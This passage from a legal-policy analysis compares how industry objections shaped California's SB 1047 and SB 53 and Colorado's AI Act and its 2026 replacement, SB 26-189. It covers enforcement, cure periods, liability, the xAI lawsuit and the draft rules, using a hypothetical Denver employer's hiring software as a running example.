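OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day, arguing that risks such as biological weapons are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It mentioned the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models only to object that state bodies would do this work. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow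 innovation* (2024). This described the letter fairly but did not answer OpenAI's argument, because a company can consistently think that a rule is sensible and that the wrong government is making it.

The House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who opposed the bill, wrote on August 19 that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, announced while Newsom was considering a veto that its concerns from May remained.

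Supporters of stricter rules complained that the amendments went too far. In *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, Consumer Watchdog noted that the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. The complaint has some merit where deterrence is concerned. The amendments removed the threat of prosecution for lying, most penalties that could apply before harm occurred, and the office that would have looked for violations. They kept uncapped damages after a catastrophe and the state's power to ask a court to block a dangerous release. The changes would have greatly weakened deterrence for developers that considered a disaster very unlikely, but only slightly for developers that expected one.

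### What Newsom objected to

Newsom's veto message of September 29 dealt almost entirely with the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk.

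In his veto message, Governor Newsom did not criticize the attorney general's role, the penalties or the injunctions. His one direct comment on enforcement supported it, saying that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He also agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the central argument of OpenAI's letter, that a state has no role where national security is involved.

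Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 supported a law that covered more kinds of models or based its rules more on how people used them, but the law he signed a year later did neither.

### What California enacted in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts. The group published its recommendations in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on them. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as a law that relies on disclosure. The law's full duties apply to developers that meet the same computing and revenue thresholds as in the Illinois law. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish a report when they release a new model.

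SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no board. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and the maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because its penalties do not depend on harm. The developer in the blackout example, which skipped tests its own protocol required, could owe a penalty under SB 53 even if no attack happened. As in Illinois, though, a developer does not break any rule by following a weak plan.

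Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the reports on but cannot seek penalties itself. SB 1047 would have sent the reports straight to the attorney general. Legislators also narrowed what counts as an incident. Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

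Many of these choices match requests that Anthropic made in July 2024 and that SB 1047 had met only in part:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new state regulator for advanced models | Division abolished, board kept | No board |
| Penalties before harm only for failing to publish or follow a plan, for false statements, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Main penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Penalties for disclosure failures and for not following the plan, without proof of harm |
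| Liability after a catastrophe that depends on the quality of the plan | Adopted, as one of four factors | No new liability for harm |
| 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Contractors covered | Contractors not covered |
| No identity checks by operators of computing clusters | Checks required | No checks |

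The third row is the important exception, because SB 53 left out liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had called this liability the core of its proposal, since without it a company could publish a very weak plan and risk only bad publicity. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It had described SB 1047 less harshly in August 2024, when it welcomed that companies could decide the details of their own protocols.

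Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed under SB 53, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may show how often developers report problems without revealing which developers do.

### Which objections were about enforcement

Anthropic's response to the amendments suggests that its objections were mostly about enforcement. It accepted from the start that developers should have to adopt safety plans, and it moved from withholding support to cautious approval after legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and most penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm.

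The complaints about perjury also concerned enforcement, but perjury does not seem to have been the deciding issue for those who raised it. In the letter that complained about perjury, Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional, that existing criminal law already covered the main dangers, and that regulation should begin only when a product reaches consumers. No change to the penalties could have met those objections. Meta's complaint about modified models also concerned the duty the bill imposed rather than the penalties.

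The trade groups' response to SB 53 supports the same conclusion. That bill had no perjury provision, no new regulator, no audits and a penalty cap that large companies could easily afford. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. In 2024 the Chamber of Progress had told senators that the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed had "no basis in reality", and a group that believes this has no reason to accept even a low-cost duty to plan for them. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet were more flexible and opposed SB 53 unless it was amended further. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

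OpenAI objected to regulation by a state, but its objection proved less firm than the letter suggested. By 2026 the company supported the Illinois law, which requires audits and has larger penalties than SB 53 but imposes no general duty of reasonable care.

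## How industry objections changed and then replaced Colorado's enforcement

Colorado's legislators rewrote the enforcement provisions of SB 24-205 within weeks of its introduction, mostly in one set of Senate amendments. The changes did not satisfy the act's critics, who objected mainly to its duties and less to who would enforce them. In 2026 the legislature replaced the act with a law that imposes fewer duties and gives companies time to fix most violations before the state can sue.

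### The bill introduced in April 2024

Senator Robert Rodriguez's original bill let district attorneys enforce the act alongside the attorney general. The duties were to start on July 1, 2025. For the first year, a prosecutor who thought a company deserved a chance to correct a violation had to notify it and wait 60 days before suing. After that, offering the chance was optional. The bill listed factors for that decision, including the number of violations, the company's size, the likelihood of injury to the public, and whether a human or technical error had probably caused the problem.

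The original affirmative defense had a simpler framework requirement than the final one. According to the text published by the Colorado General Assembly, a company needed a program that complied with the NIST AI RMF, another recognized framework, or one the attorney general had designated. The company did not also have to follow ISO/IEC 42001. It did have to encourage feedback and discover the violation through that feedback or adversarial testing. Within 60 days of discovering the violation, it had to cure it, notify the prosecutor and provide evidence that it had mitigated any harm.

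The bill already ruled out private suits, in almost the same words as the final act. Unlike the final act, it would also have required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and companies to label AI-generated images, audio and video.

### The amendments of May 2 and the final week

The Senate amended the bill on May 2, 2024, and passed it the next day. The amended text, also published by the Colorado General Assembly, dropped enforcement by district attorneys, the cure period, and the provisions on general-purpose models and AI-generated content. It also rewrote the defense, which changed again before the final votes on May 8.

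| | Introduced in April | Senate version of May 2 | Act signed on May 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could enforce it | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Cure period after official notice | 60 days in the first year, if the prosecutor thought it warranted | None | None |
| Framework needed for the defense | NIST, or another recognized or designated one | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized or designated one | The same, but another recognized framework had to be at least as strict as the act |
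| How the company had to find the violation | Feedback or adversarial testing | Feedback, adversarial testing or internal review | Feedback, adversarial testing or internal review |
| What it then had to do | Cure it within 60 days, notify the prosecutor and show that it had mitigated the harm | Nothing specified | Cure it, with no deadline |
| Start of the duties | July 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

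For a few days, the draft defense protected a company that found a violation and did nothing about it. Legislators fixed this before the final votes, but Texas left a similar gap in its law a year later.

The official texts give dates for these changes but no reasons, so matching an amendment to an objection is partly guesswork. Removing the district attorneys fits the usual business argument that companies need one office to interpret a vague duty. Delaying the start by seven months gave companies more time to prepare. But dropping the cure period made the bill harsher for business, so not all of the May 2 amendments were concessions.

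The new defense made up for part of that loss. A company that found its own violation no longer had to meet a 60-day deadline or report the correction to qualify. But the defense did not cover companies that learned of a violation from the state, and the cure period would have helped them too.

The changes could have made the framework requirement harder for the Denver employer to meet and the discovery requirement easier. If it followed NIST but not ISO/IEC 42001, it could have met the framework requirement in the April version but probably not in the May version. If it discovered the age bias through its annual review, it could have met the May discovery requirement, but it could have met the April one only if the review included adversarial testing.

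In the final week, legislators also changed two exemptions. The May 2 version exempted AI systems that complied with standards "established by a federal agency", even if those standards were less strict than the act. A company could have argued plausibly that following NIST's framework exempted its systems from the act altogether. The final text required the standards to be at least as strict as the act, which made that argument much weaker. Legislators loosened the exemption for insurers, which on May 2 still required a written AI program under insurance rules at least as strict as the act. The final version exempted any insurer subject to the state's separate law on algorithms in insurance.

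### Why the protections did not settle the dispute

Polis signed the act, but in his signing statement he worried about compliance costs and a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. A month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez jointly promised businesses a revision. One idea was to rely less on mandatory reports to the attorney general and more on ordinary investigations after a problem arose.

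The presumption of reasonable care could not have resolved these objections. The work needed to qualify for it accounted for much of the cost that businesses complained about, and the defense for corrected violations required still more work. The presumption also left the definition of algorithmic discrimination unchanged, so a company could still face a lawsuit over unequal results that nobody had intended.

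#### The 2025 revision

Rodriguez tried to revise the act the following spring. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have repealed developers' and deployers' duty of reasonable care and the related presumption. It would also have ended the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, as business groups had asked in December 2024, and defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing discrimination law.

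The bill would have exempted many more small businesses. Deployers with fewer than 500 employees could at first have skipped the risk program and impact assessments. That limit would have fallen to 250 in 2028 and 100 in 2029. A separate exemption covered software used only to recruit outside candidates. The Denver employer, with 300 staff, would have had no deployer duties for its hiring software until spring 2029 if it used the software as intended and met a few other conditions.

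In exchange, the bill would have made the affirmative defense very hard to use. A company would have had to meet all of these conditions:

- it discovered the violation through adversarial testing or an internal review, not through user feedback
- it cured the violation within seven days
- it otherwise complied with the act and with the recognized frameworks throughout
- the violation was inadvertent, did not result from negligence, and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers

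In the earlier example, the Denver employer stopped using the scores in the week it found the bias, but it could hardly have reread 500 applications and reconsidered every rejected candidate within seven days. It had also scored exactly 1,000 applicants over 50, so if scoring alone counted as affecting someone, it would have been one person over the limit.

The proposal suited businesses that wanted fewer duties more than those that wanted credit for following standards. It went further than the business groups had asked by repealing the duty of care, but it left out their request that conformity with NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 count as meeting the related requirements. Rodriguez withdrew the bill in May 2025.

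In the August special session, legislators managed only to postpone the act to June 30, 2026. The bill's title still refers to measures "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but the Colorado General Assembly's text does little except change the date, and it leaves the duty of care, the presumption and the defense in place.

#### The xAI lawsuit

Opposition then moved to the federal courts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he singled out Colorado's act for criticism in the order. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, arguing among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech.

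The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. It argued that the act denied people equal protection of the law because it pressed companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some deliberate efforts to favor diversity. The act allowed those efforts through an exception in its definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered AI systems used solely to expand a company's pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

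Colorado's presumption and defense were of little use against such a lawsuit. They could help a company win a case under the act, but xAI and the Justice Department argued that the state could not impose the act's duties at all.

The attorney general and xAI soon agreed to pause enforcement, and the court ordered the pause on April 27. Colorado gave up little, since the act was not due to take effect for another two months and legislators were about to replace it.

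### What SB 26-189 requires

After two years of argument over the Colorado AI Act, Rodriguez and Senator James Coleman introduced its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, four days after the court's order. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 on May 7 and the House 57 to 6 on May 9, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill history.

The new law applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Denver employer's software qualifies because it rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications.

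From January 1, 2027, developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data, known limitations and proper monitoring. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, and can do so with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's part in it, and explain how to get more information. The person can then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

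The act the Colorado General Assembly passed contains no general duty to prevent discrimination and does not require a risk program, an impact assessment, an annual review or a report to the state about discrimination. It does not mention NIST or ISO/IEC 42001. Following either standard may help a company keep good records, but gives it no legal protection under the act.

The old presumption no longer protects companies, because their liability under the new law does not depend on whether they took reasonable care. If the attorney general accuses the Denver employer of failing to send rejection notices, the dispute will be about whether it sent them and what they contained.

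Suppose the employer sends every notice and offers human review, but never checks its software for age bias, and the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could have argued that a careful employer would have checked. The employer has not violated SB 26-189, and a claim about the bias has to be brought under older discrimination law.

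The new law has no exemption for small deployers, but it also drops the duties from which the old law exempted them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

### The return of the cure period

SB 26-189 keeps enforcement exclusively with the attorney general. It also restores the 60-day cure period that legislators deleted in May 2024 and makes it available for three years instead of one.

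If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, he or she must send a notice before suing, and may sue if the company does not cure it within 60 days. The text does not expressly bar a lawsuit over a cured violation, but the notice period would be almost pointless if such lawsuits were allowed. This protection is much easier to use than the 2024 defense because a company does not have to find the violation itself, follow any framework or prove anything about its general conduct.

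For example, the Denver employer's rejection letters might fail to mention the right to human review. After a notice from the attorney general, the employer could correct the letters, resend them to everyone it had rejected and offer the reviews. If it had already filled the jobs, the attorney general might decide that a cure was impossible and sue without waiting. The act leaves that judgment to the attorney general and does not define a cure.

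The attorney general also does not have to offer a cure period after showing that the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. Both words are likely to cause disputes. "Knowingly" could mean that the company knew what it was doing, or that it knew its conduct was illegal. If an employer sent the same defective letter to 500 people, the attorney general could count 500 violations and call them repeated, while the employer would call it one mistake. The employer's reading makes more sense, because automated systems usually repeat their mistakes and a cure period that excluded such mistakes would rarely apply.

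If a violation comes to light only after a lawsuit over something else has begun, the court may treat the company's cure within 60 days of written notice as a reason to reduce the penalty. Penalties can still be large, because the Consumer Protection Act's maximums apply to each violation.

The attorney general must report to legislators every January, starting in 2028, on the number of lawsuits filed and completed, the number of cure periods offered, and the number of companies that failed to use them. These reports could show whether the cure period leads companies to fix problems or merely delays enforcement. The attorney general will be able to sue without warning once the cure period ends on January 1, 2030. The clause that ends it also repeals the reporting duty, so legislators will probably receive only two reports.

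### Private suits and the division of fault

The 2026 act states twice that it creates no new private right of action, but it excludes private claims less thoroughly than the 2024 act did. It lacks the 2024 act's reference to "any other law" and expressly preserves existing rights, including those under the Consumer Protection Act.

A rejected applicant might argue that the Consumer Protection Act lets her sue over a missing notice. She would probably lose, because SB 26-189 overrides any part of that act that conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive authority. She might do better to cite the missing notice as evidence in a negligence or discrimination case, which nothing in SB 26-189 prevents.

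The act is more helpful to people who bring discrimination claims. Section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide fault between the deployer and the developer according to their relative responsibility, though the developer is liable only for uses it intended or provided for.

Suppose an older applicant proves discrimination and a jury awards her $100,000. The jury finds the Denver employer 70 percent at fault for never testing the software and the developer 30 percent at fault for building bias into it. The employer would normally owe $70,000 and the developer $30,000. If the developer had gone out of business, the applicant could collect the developer's share from the employer only if existing law already allowed that, because the act creates no new joint liability.

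The act also voids contract terms that would make a developer or its customer pay for the other's discrimination. A software company could not pass its $30,000 share on to the employer through its standard contract, although it could insure against the cost. A developer can still require a customer to cover its costs if the developer provided the required documentation and the customer used the software in a way the developer had not intended.

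The notices make these provisions more important, because a rejected applicant can request the name of the software and its developer and so find out whom to sue besides the employer. Complying with SB 26-189 is no defense to her claim. Developers therefore gained less from the replacement than deployers did. Developers no longer face a state lawsuit for failing to take reasonable care, but the new law makes it clearer that victims of discrimination can sue them.

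### The October 2026 draft rules

SB 26-189 required the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on correction, human review and the notices that follow an unfavorable decision. It also allowed other rules, including rules on the meaning of "materially influence". The attorney general filed a first draft in August 2026, promised a revision by September 23 and scheduled a public hearing for October 26.

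A drafting error could expose some of these rules to legal challenge. The act's final section lists the provisions that took effect when Polis signed it, so that the attorney general could start work. The list includes section 6-1-1706(6), on adding parties to lawsuits, but legislators almost certainly meant subsection (5), which contains the general power to write rules. Read literally, the act does not grant that power until January 1, so a company could challenge a rule on "materially influence" that the attorney general adopted before then. A court would probably correct the mistake, since the rest of the list covers rulemaking and its funding.

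The revised draft appeared on October 6. Crenshaw (2026) criticized it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The letter covers the start date, the law's reach, the information people can demand, and human review.

#### The start date

The draft kept January 1, 2027 as the rules' effective date. In a cover letter, the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance.

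The Chamber replied that the statement was not binding and did not explain which violations were egregious. It asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them, or for a grace period or staged deadlines. If the attorney general had no power to delay the rules, the Chamber wanted them to include the enforcement policy and clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations meant systemic or uncorrected ones. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the short time available.

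The Chamber was right that the promise is weak. Weiser cannot serve another term and leaves office in January 2027, so a successor will make almost every decision about enforcing the new law. But companies that act in good faith can also rely on the statute's cure period, which gives most of them 60 days to fix a mistake whatever the next attorney general's priorities are.

#### Which decisions the law covers

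The October draft again includes a rebuttable presumption, but this one works against companies. Under the draft, as Crenshaw describes it, software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, or that the company consistently applied a fixed cutoff. An employer might show that it rejected every applicant without a nursing license, whatever their score.

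The Chamber objected that the presumption confuses agreement with influence. If a manager carefully reads an application and reaches the same conclusion as the software, the presumption applies even if the software changed nothing. The criticism is reasonable because the statute requires the output to affect the outcome. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether a score persuaded a manager who agreed with it, and the company is best placed to keep records that would show this. Without some presumption, an employer could avoid the law by having someone glance at each score before approving it.

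#### Sources of data and scores

The draft requires deployers to name the sources of the personal data behind an unfavorable decision, including specific data brokers, schools and employers. It also presumes that a deployer knows where its software vendor got the data. The Chamber wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records".

The Chamber's argument about naming sources is weak. The statute requires the "types, categories, and sources of personal data", which most naturally means the sources themselves. An applicant also cannot ask a data broker to correct an error without knowing which broker made it. The Chamber's objection to presuming that deployers know their vendors' sources is stronger, because the statute requires this information only to the extent that the deployer receives it from the developer.

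The draft would also let people see the final score or ranking that the software gave them. The Chamber warned that applicants could use scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates. That risk is real for fraud detection, but a single hiring score would reveal little about how the software produced it.

#### Human review

The Chamber argued that the draft's human review provisions are more prescriptive than the statute, which it said requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider the relevant evidence, have enough information to understand the software's output, and not defer to that output by default. The attorney general therefore has more room to write detailed rules on human review than the Chamber suggested.

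Consumer groups thought the draft was too lenient. In joint comments, the privacy advocacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called it a positive step but argued that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Rules can fix only part of that problem. For example, the attorney general can explain when human review is commercially reasonable but cannot remove those words from the statute.

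### Rules and lawsuit in December 2026

In early December 2026, the rules still appeared to be in draft, less than a month before the statutory deadline. Zweifel-Keegan reported on November 20 that SB 26-189 was still due to take effect on January 1.

It is less clear when the state can enforce SB 26-189. The April order covers any law "amending" the 2024 act, and SB 26-189 describes itself as repealing and reenacting the old provisions "with amendments", so the pause probably applies to the new law too. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement of the new law as suspended because of the xAI case. The attorney general could argue that the legislature replaced the old act instead of amending it, but suing a company before the court clarified its order would be risky.

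Under the order, the pause cannot end until the rules are finished and the court has issued a ruling. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December. Companies may therefore have to comply from January 1 with a law that the state cannot yet enforce. Ignoring it would be unwise, because the order restrains the attorney general but does not suspend companies' duties, and the state might later sue over violations during the pause.

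The replacement also changed what the lawsuit can challenge. SB 26-189 has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no exception for efforts to increase diversity, so most of what the Justice Department challenged on equal protection grounds is gone. xAI could still argue that the required documentation and notices force companies to speak. That claim would be harder to win than an attack on the old act, because courts often allow states to require factual disclosures from businesses.
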